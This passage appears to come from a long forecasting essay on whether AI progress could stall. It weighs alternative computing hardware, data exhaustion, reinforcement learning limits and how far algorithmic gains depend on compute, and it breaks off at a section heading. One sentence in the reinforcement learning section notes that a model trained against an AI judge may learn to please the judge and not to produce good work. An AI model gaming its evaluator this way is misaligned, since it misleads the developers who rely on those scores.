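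Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Like Hala Point, IBM's NorthPole keeps memory and processing together, but it does ordinary digital arithmetic without spikes. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and measured about 73 times the energy efficiency of the GPU with the next-shortest delay. GPUs are inefficient when responses must be very fast, because they cannot process many requests together, so the gain would be smaller for a busy service that can tolerate some delay.

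Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that neither neuromorphic nor photonic computing is ready for production at the scale of leading models.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but copying its hardware might save less energy than that figure suggests. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) roughly estimate that an H100 uses less than ten times as much energy for an 8-bit operation as the brain uses each time a synapse fires. If that is right, most of the brain's advantage comes from learning with fewer operations, which better methods might achieve on ordinary chips.

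### Thermodynamic chips

Designers of ordinary chips try to suppress the random motion of electrons, while thermodynamic chips use it to compute. Extropic's chips consist of p-bits, circuits that flip at random between +1 and −1. Each p-bit has up to 16 neighbors, and it takes the value +1 with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(h + ΣJs)))

Here s is the state of a neighbor, J is the strength of that neighbor's influence, and h is the p-bit's own bias. Programmers choose h and J so that the p-bits settle most often into patterns that are good answers. Reading the chip gives one of these patterns, such as a plausible picture from an image-generating model.

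*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič et al., 2026) estimates that one round of updates on Extropic's Z1 chip, with about 250,000 p-bits, would use 3 × 10^−10 joules. Each round combines about 4 million inputs (16 per p-bit), or roughly 10^16 inputs per joule. A digital chip performs about a thousand times fewer operations per joule. However, each input on the Z1 is a single bit, and the chip must average many samples to produce a precise number. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so each further bit of precision requires four times as many samples.

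The advertised gain is smaller for tasks closer to what agents need. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) promises up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs "for the right workloads". For a model resembling the transformer, the design behind today's language models, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimates a gain of over 100 times. Neither figure was measured on Z1, and Amico and colleagues ran all their demonstrations in software.

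Some of the hardware exists. Extropic (2025) tested a first chip, X0, and found that its circuits worked, but called the chip too small to be commercially useful. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine that spreads its p-bits over several chips and matches the results of a GPU if the chips exchange information often enough. Normal Computing, another startup, claimed gains of up to 1,000 times for its CN101 chip when it sent the design to the factory, before it could test the chip.

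### Adiabatic and superconducting circuits

A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. It therefore never has to erase a bit, and the Landauer limit does not apply. The most practical version, adiabatic CMOS, uses ordinary transistors. In a normal chip the voltage on a wire changes abruptly, and the energy turns into heat. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply:

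heat per switch ≈ (R × C / t) × C × V²

R is the resistance of the circuit, C its capacitance, V the voltage and t the time the change takes. Making the change ten times slower cuts the heat by a factor of ten.

Frank and Edwards modeled gains of up to about 400-fold over conventional CMOS, but only for chips that run slowly at very low power. At standard voltages, the gain was at most about 21-fold. Sandia National Laboratories sent a test chip to the factory in 2020, but in 2023 the resonators that would recycle the energy still had to be prototyped.

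The loss of speed is expensive. Suppose an adiabatic H100 ran at a tenth of the speed and used a tenth of the energy per operation. Matching one ordinary H100 would take ten of these chips. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost an extra $270,000 and save about $2,700 of electricity over five years. Adiabatic circuits would be worth using only if chips became much cheaper, or if engineers stacked so many layers of transistors that heat became the main constraint.

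Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, usually at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Their switches use extremely little energy, but cooling the circuits takes much more. Moving one joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature takes at least 74 joules of work ((300 − 4) / 4), and real refrigerators need several times as much.

A team at Yokohama National University reported a 4-bit superconducting processor in 2020 and estimated that circuits of this type could be about 80 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips, even counting the energy used for cooling. The processor had about 20,000 switches, compared with the H100's 80 billion transistors. Markov had already noted in a 2014 review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, that reversible superconducting circuits apparently did not scale to large sizes.

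### Why quantum computers would not speed up training in general

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. A set of n qubits can be in a combination of all 2^n strings of n bits, each with a number called an amplitude, and a single operation can change all the amplitudes at once. Reading the qubits gives only one of these strings, at random, with probabilities that depend on the amplitudes, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer in parallel and read out the right one. A quantum algorithm helps only if it makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

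Nobody has found a way to speed up neural network training in general with a quantum computer. The computer would first have to load ordinary text and images piece by piece, which can cancel out any time saved later. Developers also need to read out billions of trained weights, but each measurement of the qubits reveals only a little information. Neural networks also apply nonlinear functions at every layer, which is difficult on a quantum computer because operations on qubits are linear.

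Backpropagation, today's training method, is also hard to beat. It works out how to adjust every weight at once, using only a few times as much computation as running the model. The usual methods for training quantum circuits need separate measurements for each adjustable setting.

Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one item among a million in about a thousand steps. But training doesn't need a blind search, because backpropagation calculates which way to change each weight. Correcting errors would also make each quantum step much slower than a step on a GPU, which could cancel the gain. Markov expected quantum computers to be useful only in niches, since they are no faster at basic tasks such as sorting. One of those niches, simulating chemistry, might help engineers find better materials for ordinary chips.

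### What free arithmetic would be worth

Most of these machines make arithmetic cheaper, but arithmetic is only part of the energy bill. If it uses a share f of a system's energy and a new device makes it g times as efficient, the gain for the whole system is:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / g)

Suppose arithmetic uses 30% of a system's energy. If that fell to zero, the system would still use the other 70%, mostly to move data, so its energy efficiency would improve 1.43-fold (1 / 0.7). CMOS chips have recently improved by that much in about a year.

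| Share of energy used by arithmetic | Overall gain if arithmetic is 10 times as efficient | Overall gain if arithmetic is free |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |

Fetching data from memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh cite figures for an older generation of chips, on which fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules and an arithmetic operation took only a few. A language model has to keep rereading both its weights and its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a text of 128,000 tokens, the weights take up 140 gigabytes and the cache another 43. Agents build up long texts like this as they work.

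In-memory computing has an advantage here because it also avoids moving the weights. If moving weights took 40% of the energy and arithmetic 30%, eliminating both would improve energy efficiency 3.3-fold. The key-value cache would remain a problem, since it grows as the model processes text and flash memory is slow to rewrite.

Agents may also shift energy use back toward arithmetic. They read long inputs, which a chip can process in parallel, so it can use each weight many times after fetching it once. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) argues that this, together with serving many users at once, makes efficient arithmetic more valuable. If arithmetic's share of the energy rose to 60%, eliminating that energy use would make chips 2.5 times as energy-efficient, equivalent to nearly three years of progress at the recent pace of CMOS.

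### Converters and limited precision

Analog and photonic processors still depend on digital chips for memory and control, so they have to convert signals in both directions. *SKYLIGHT* uses a standard formula for the power of a converter:

power ∝ 2^b / (b + 1) × f

In this formula, b is the number of bits and f is the number of conversions per second. Going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies the power by about 9, and going from 8 to 12 multiplies it by another 11.

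Larger arrays spread the overhead of conversion over more arithmetic. A grid of 128 by 128 weights does 128 multiplications for each output it converts, and Physics World reports that Lightmatter's design could grow to 512 by 512. *LightMat-HP* (2026) reports that another photonic system's efficiency rose from 1.2 billion to 39 billion operations per joule as the matrices grew from 16 to 1,024 numbers across. Even the higher figure is far below a GPU's, and most of the system's overhead comes from its interfaces and digital logic.

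But a larger array adds up more terms, so its output covers a wider range, and a converter with a fixed number of bits loses the small differences. Lightmatter partly solved this by amplifying the signal before converting it, at the risk of cutting off the largest values.

The trend toward lower-precision numbers helps analog machines, since developers now run models with 4-bit weights, which a cell with 16 levels can store. Training is harder because it consists largely of small changes to the weights, and such a cell cannot record a change of a tenth of a percent.

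Small errors could matter more for agents than for image recognition. Suppose each task takes 200 steps and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the agent finishes 82% of its tasks, but at 99.5% it finishes only 37%.

### Prices and lead times

Kurzweil's argument is about how much computing a dollar buys, but most claims for new hardware are about energy. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an H100, so a machine with the same purchase price that used no electricity would lower the five-year total by only about 9%. Such a machine would be worth more to a company that cannot get enough power for a new data center.

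New platforms would also have to be made in very large numbers. Lightmatter's processor does about a fifteenth as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so matching the 1.5 million H100 equivalents in the largest known data center would take more than 22 million of them. Both Lightmatter's processor and the IBM and Micron prototype stack chips, which requires advanced packaging that is already scarce.

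Extropic announced X0 in October 2025, finished the design of Z1 in the summer of 2026 and plans to give early users access in 2027. That is fast for a new kind of chip, partly because ordinary factories can make it. But early access is still far from producing millions of chips.

CMOS will probably keep improving into the 2030s, which leaves several years to develop an in-memory or thermodynamic chip for running agents. The bigger risk is that spending on chips levels off first. If that happens around 2029, a platform that becomes competitive in 2035 would be too late to prevent a slowdown, though it could end one.

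### The hardware lottery

A better machine might also fail because nobody has a good model to run on it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, described this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. For example, researchers had the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only after GPUs, developed for video games, proved good at multiplying matrices.

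Chips and methods have since adapted to each other. GPUs are well suited to models made of large matrix multiplications, such as transformers, and Nvidia designs new GPUs around those models. Patel and Singh describe a series of changes to attention that all reduce how much a chip reads from memory. A chip that works differently therefore has to compete with years of such adjustments, and researchers have little reason to develop methods for a chip that hardly anyone owns.

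Extropic had to redesign the transformer to use its Z1 chip for language. In the new design, weights have only 4 bits, each output depends on four inputs, and a more local operation replaces ordinary attention. A separate digital chip does the work that Z1 can't. Extropic found that these models improve predictably with size, much as ordinary transformers do. Someone would have to pay for a very large training run, probably on GPUs, to find out whether that holds for a leading model.

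### Could AI speed up the change?

AI might weaken this lock-in by designing chips faster and rewriting software for them. The best evidence comes from Jalapeño, a conventional digital chip that OpenAI designed to run language models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says AI helped its engineers get from the initial design to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory, in nine months. AI also helped improve the arithmetic circuits.

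AI then helped with the software. Within two months, the team used OpenAI's coding agent to get three models running well on the chip, though it had not originally planned for those models. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. These successes may not be typical, because OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the inference-code tasks the company's researchers gave them in October.

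Faster design shortens only part of the process. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that the project began in mid-2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, which would be around autumn 2025. OpenAI plans to start using the chip in its data centers by the end of 2026. If AI had eliminated the nine months of design, the time from initial design to first use would have fallen from roughly 23 months to 14, a 1.6-fold speed-up. Those 14 months are for manufacturing, testing and preparing for production.

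AI may help more with unusual hardware, where good design tools are scarce. In 2014, Markov wrote that the lack of scalable automated design was one factor limiting analog circuits. Agents could also adapt existing programs to a new chip, although a machine like Z1 needs newly trained models as well as new code.

But AI is also helping to improve the established chips that new kinds of computer have to overtake. Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed to minimize the movement of data, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems OpenAI compared it with. That is more than the 1.43-fold gain in the example above, where arithmetic used no energy, and Jalapeño needed no new physics.

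The gains in this table are rough estimates for a whole system, except where it says otherwise.

| Platform | Maturity in late 2026 | Plausible gain in energy efficiency | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | Prototypes run networks with about 10 million weights | 2–3× for running models, little for training | Precision, converters and slow rewriting |
| Photonic | Processors run small models, and one helped a GPU run a large language model | About 1.4× if only arithmetic is optical and uses 30% of the energy | Converters and data movement |
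| Neuromorphic | Large research systems, and a 3-billion-weight language model on NorthPole | Large for very fast responses or sparse activity, unproven for leading models | Few leading models suit it |
| Thermodynamic | Small test chips, with Z1 due to reach early users in 2027 | Unknown (Extropic estimates over 100× for a redesigned transformer) | Needs new models, and precise numbers take many samples |
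| Adiabatic CMOS | Test chip and simulations | Up to 21× at standard voltages in modeled circuits, less for a whole system | Slow operation requires many more chips |
| Superconducting | 4-bit processor | Unknown (80× estimated for logic, including cooling) | Cooling and scaling up |
| Quantum | Useful only for special problems | None known for training in general | No suitable algorithm, and slow input and output |

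## The view that the limit lies in training methods, not hardware

Some prominent researchers think AI agents could level off even with plentiful compute, and that further progress depends more on a new way of learning than on new hardware. New kinds of computer would mostly make today's training methods cheaper, and these researchers doubt that would be enough. If they are right, a hardware stall would do little extra harm, because more chips would not raise the limit on what agents can do.

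The evidence supports a weaker claim, that current training methods work much better on tasks that software can check than on tasks that need judgment, though agents have been improving at both.

### What LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in March 2025 that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. LeCun thinks they lack a world model, an internal model that a system can use to predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

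LeCun argues that text is a poor source for such a model. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) has processed about 10^14 bytes of text. A four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about as much data, at roughly 2 million bytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn mainly from video. Nobody can predict exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, so LeCun's designs predict a compressed summary of the missing part of a scene rather than every pixel.

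Agents are weak where LeCun would expect. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of poor perception, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. But if horizons for visual tasks also grow tenfold a year, visual computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months. The comparison of bytes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people born blind learn to speak and reason without that visual data.

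Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the ability AI lacks is generalization, or applying what it has learned to new situations. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said AI was returning to an age of research. He thought a hundred times more compute would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

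Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it. Another student practices for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Training like the first student's would explain why a model can score highly on hard tests and then, when asked to fix a bug, reintroduce one it had just fixed. Sutskever expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

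Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people would say, not to predict the consequences of their own actions. He argued that they have no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens there can show whether they were right. Sutton wants agents that learn continually from the results of their actions, as animals do. The weights of today's models normally stay fixed after training, however many jobs the agent does.

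Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton now sees training on human text as another method that relies on human knowledge, and expects learning from experience to overtake it.

The three disagree about the remedy. Sutton puts reinforcement learning at the center, while LeCun would use it sparingly. All three made their claims before the 2026 results, which are the best test of those claims so far.

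### When the text runs out

The most concrete reason to expect a ceiling is that pretraining needs ever more text, and people have written only so much. A standard approximation for the compute in a training run is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it reads. For any amount of compute, some ratio of tokens to weights gives the lowest loss. If that ratio is m, then D = m × N, and the amount of text needed is:

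D ≈ √(C × m / 6)

The amount of text therefore has to grow with the square root of compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers would need about 2.2 times as much text each year.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training text will run out sooner than people used to think, because the number of training tokens per weight that makes the best use of compute has risen. A 2022 DeepMind study put it at about 20, and Meta later found 40 for its largest Llama 3 model. Many newer models are sparse, which means they use only some of their weights for each token. They get more out of the same compute but need more text. A model that uses an eighth of its weights at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active weight as one that uses them all, and a model that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many.

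The table applies the formula to a run of Grok 4's size and to the runs Nesov expected the largest systems of 2026 and 2028 to allow.

| Training compute | Dense model (m = 40) | One weight in 8 active (m = 120) | One weight in 32 active (m = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 58 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | 141 trillion |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (2026 system) | 163 trillion | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
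| 5 × 10^28 FLOP (2028 system) | 577 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Developers can reuse text, and in a 2023 experiment, training on the same text five times worked nearly as well as training once on five times as much new text. Forty trillion tokens used five times would then be nearly as useful as 200 trillion new ones, enough for a run of Grok 4's size but only half of what the sparsest 2026 model would need. For the 2028 model, Nesov imagines 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, which would probably not work well. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of useful public text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

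A more detailed scaling law shows what would happen next:

L = E + a / N^x + b / D^y

Here a, b, x and y are constants, and the other symbols mean what they did before. If D stops growing, the last term stays fixed. With this kind of training, a larger model can then bring the loss closer to E + b / D^y but never below it, however many chips the developer buys.

In practice the limit would be gradual. Nesov notes that loss can keep falling for up to about 60 repetitions of the training data, and that training twice on text filtered for quality can work better than using a larger unfiltered collection. One reader objected that the experiment used less than a trillion tokens. Larger collections may already be repetitive, with dozens of explanations of the same equation, so each extra pass might teach a model less.

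Stanford assembles an expert panel every five years for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel's 2026 report also finds that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on both data and compute, and that the frontier is shifting toward reasoning and inference compute (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks future progress will depend on better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller models.

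This only partly supports the view that hardware doesn't matter. The panel blames the cost of compute as well as the shortage of data, and models that reason for longer need more chips to run. It also warns that few people predicted the past five years and that the next five could be just as surprising.

Developers have sources of data other than human text, including video and text written by AI. The most important so far is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. If reinforcement learning could keep improving agents without more human text, a shortage of that text would matter much less.

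### Why reinforcement learning needs answers it can check

In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and software scores each one. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / spread of the group's scores

If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 16 attempts, that is 81% if p is one in ten, 1.6% if p is one in a thousand, and practically zero if p is one in a million. The method therefore improves a model at tasks it can already do occasionally. Developers partly get around this limit by starting with easier problems, since a model that has mastered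 those may begin to succeed at harder ones.

The method also needs a reliable score. Software can run a program's tests or compare a number with the right answer millions of times a day. But success in some work is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that no substitute for real-world feedback will teach a model good research taste, because even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter.

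Developers can use another model as the judge, but the model in training may then learn to produce work the judge rates highly instead of work that is good. This makes training harder but doesn't rule it out, because a judge only has to be right more often than wrong to give some useful feedback. People also learn taste from teachers who are sometimes mistaken.

It is also uncertain whether checkability explains the whole pattern. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used records of agents' attempts at METR's tasks to test several explanations for why agents are so much stronger at some tasks than at others. It found little or no support for any of them, probably because of limits in the data and the method.

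### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

A more radical claim is that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that the base model already learned in pretraining. If so, agents could never get far beyond their base models, and a shortage of text for pretraining would eventually stop progress in agents as well as base models.

The main evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a base model with a 5% chance at each would solve about 5 on a single attempt, but about 99 if it had 100 attempts at each. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and the other 40 never. It would then solve about 54 on a single attempt, but only 60 with 100 attempts at each. The trained model is far more useful, but it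 can no longer solve 40 of the problems, and the base model does better beyond about 18 attempts.

Researchers at Tsinghua University found this pattern in real models in 2025. *Slowdown After 2028* recounts that the base model overtook the trained one after between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Variants of GRPO barely changed the crossing point, and longer training lowered it. Nesov suggested that the base model's score at that point might be an upper limit for the trained model, however much compute went into training. Another team got similar gains without reinforcement learning by training a model on just 1,000 worked examples, which also suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

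However, the Tsinghua experiments used at most 450 training steps. In a 2025 experiment called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a model for more than 2,000 steps, and it solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed at every attempt. A model can also get a high pass@k by luck, especially when the answer is a small number that it could guess.

The distinction between drawing out existing abilities and creating new ones is also hard to maintain on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it would succeed about 13% of the time. For anyone who needs the proof, the model has gained a new ability, even if training only drew out steps it already knew. Because agents do long tasks, such training could greatly extend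 their time horizon.

### Results on tasks that need judgment

Most tests of agents measure little of the kind of work this dispute is about. Understanding AI points out that METR's original tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require judgment.

In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America, which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

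METR (2026) had seen similar weaknesses in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged it substantially better at tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

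These results are good evidence of a gap, but they only weakly suggest a ceiling. A year earlier, METR rated the best models' test designs "clearly below the bar", and it rated those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". That is fast progress, though a design can evidently clear the bar without being useful to METR's staff. A few judgment tasks scored by one organization cannot show how steep the trend is, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

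### Earlier limits that fell

People have often said that language models would never do a certain task, and then a later model did it. In 2022 LeCun said that no future GPT would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By 2023 language models could correctly say what happens to the object. This does not refute LeCun's larger argument, because answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot to clear one.

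Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* describes three such jumps in what models could do. Around the time of GPT-4, models mastered simple question answering and language tasks. Reasoning models brought the second jump, and coding agents that suddenly worked well brought the third. Each time, models became able to do tasks that researchers had put into benchmarks because they seemed hard.

Reasoning models arrived just as press reports in 2024 said that pretraining was stalling. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls them a breakthrough in how developers train AI, and mentions continual learning, which Sutton wants, as a possible next one. This supports the critics' view that progress comes from new training methods. But developers found this method within a few years and ran it on the chips they already had. If they find the next one as quickly, the limit in training methods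 will cause a short pause at most.

A list of limits that have been overcome leaves out the ones that remain. Agents still don't learn continually from their work the way an employee does, and nobody knows how long it will take to change that.

### What the 2026 proofs add

In the fall of 2026, AI settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, as did proofs of VP ≠ VNP,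 a conjecture open since the late 1970s that is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training only draws out what the base model already had. Nobody knew the answers, so no text contained them. The base model may have had all the ingredients, and training may only have made it better at combining them. But human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known ingredients, so such a limit would still leave room for major discoveries.

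The proofs also count against the strongest version of Sutskever's complaint. Models may generalize worse than people from the same amount of practice, but they have still solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

Results in mathematics are much weaker evidence about judgment, because mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The proof checker Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so a model can practice on huge numbers of problems and get a reliable score each time. People had also chosen the problems in advance and agreed on what would count as a solution. An agent that runs a company or plans a research program has to decide what is worth doing, and may wait years to find out whether it was right.

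Still, a checker helps less than this suggests, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that the step will help solve the problem. A model working on a famous problem therefore has to judge which of many unfinished ideas to pursue. Reinforcement learning evidently taught models some of this judgment, but it is unclear how much carries over to other work.

Epoch AI's test of agents inventing a training method suggests that success at proofs doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks that software can score. Agents that had not seen the human method fell far short of it. One difference is that checking a proof takes little computing, while checking a training method means training a model, so an agent gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. Better chips would help with such work even if the deeper problem lay in how agents learn.

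## Whether better algorithms depend on growing computing power

Better algorithms depend on growing computing power, but probably only in part. With a fixed stock of chips, the same researchers would improve software more slowly than they have so far, perhaps half as fast. Whether AI systems doing research could make up the difference depends on how well extra labor can replace experiments, and published estimates of that contradict each other.

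A new method can depend on compute in two ways. Researchers may need large experiments to find it or to confirm that it works. It may also improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones, which makes it a scale-dependent algorithm.

If compute is needed only to discover better algorithms, a company with a fixed number of chips could choose its experiments more carefully, and AI researchers might help it do so. But if the benefit of an algorithm depends on scale, some past progress came from using old ideas in ever larger training runs. Better researchers could not continue that progress without more compute.

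The compute view relies on the claim that discovering better algorithms requires computing power. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only through experimental compute. The software view depends more on whether better algorithms would help as much if training runs stopped growing, because its estimates of r, the returns to research, come from years when training runs kept growing.

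### How much past progress came from scale

In 2024, researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both studies.

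The researchers began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million weights, swapping out one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The factor was 1.87 for a better way of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range, 1.67 for a newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), and 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order.

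The modern transformer's predecessor was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains together predicts that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. As an analogy, they suggest putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts do not fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

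These experiments therefore account for a gain of less than tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues could not test sparse models, training data or tokenizers (which split text into tokens), so they used estimates from other research. Including those estimates raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

To look for the missing gains, they trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. The loss of both followed the usual scaling law, L = E + a / C^b, but b was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal shows how the transformer's advantage grows with its compute:

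advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 showed no such pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once, b fell only slightly, to 0.089.

Gundlach and colleagues identified a second scale-dependent change. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach's team used published formulas, rather than experiments, to calculate the gain from this correction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took years partly because the mistake made little difference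 until training runs became huge.

The table shows their estimates for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

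The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as that total, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

When an algorithm's benefit grows with scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue even after researchers stop finding new improvements. By the formula Gundlach and colleagues use, the 2022 correction would give a gain of about 130-fold in a run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with 3.7-fold in the 2023 run. Anyone who measured progress against the old recipe would therefore record a further 35-fold gain from the increase in scale alone.

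The choice of baseline can even affect whether we measure any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of sparse transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency grows about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The estimates for 2023 therefore extend the fitted lines by almost five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two values of b were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes explained most of the progress in all these variations, so that finding is more robust than the 88% figure.

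Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model. Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute, even though it used the mistaken 2020 recipe. No published algorithm clearly explains this, so better training text is a likely cause. If data has contributed that much, the transformer's share of past progress is smaller.

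Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated how much some algorithmic gains depend on scale. They assume that sparse models give a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to learn from, probably also works better at scale, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

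Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months, a little over half as fast, in runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer alone, so without another invention of that size, it would have been much slower still.

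However, a freeze in the late 2020s would happen at a far larger scale of computing power. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may make new methods useful that do not help smaller models. If so, companies whose chips stopped improving would still have some of these newer methods to explore, and progress would slow only as they ran out. Past progress could therefore lead us to either overestimate or underestimate the effect of a freeze.

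### How much the correction matters for a software loop

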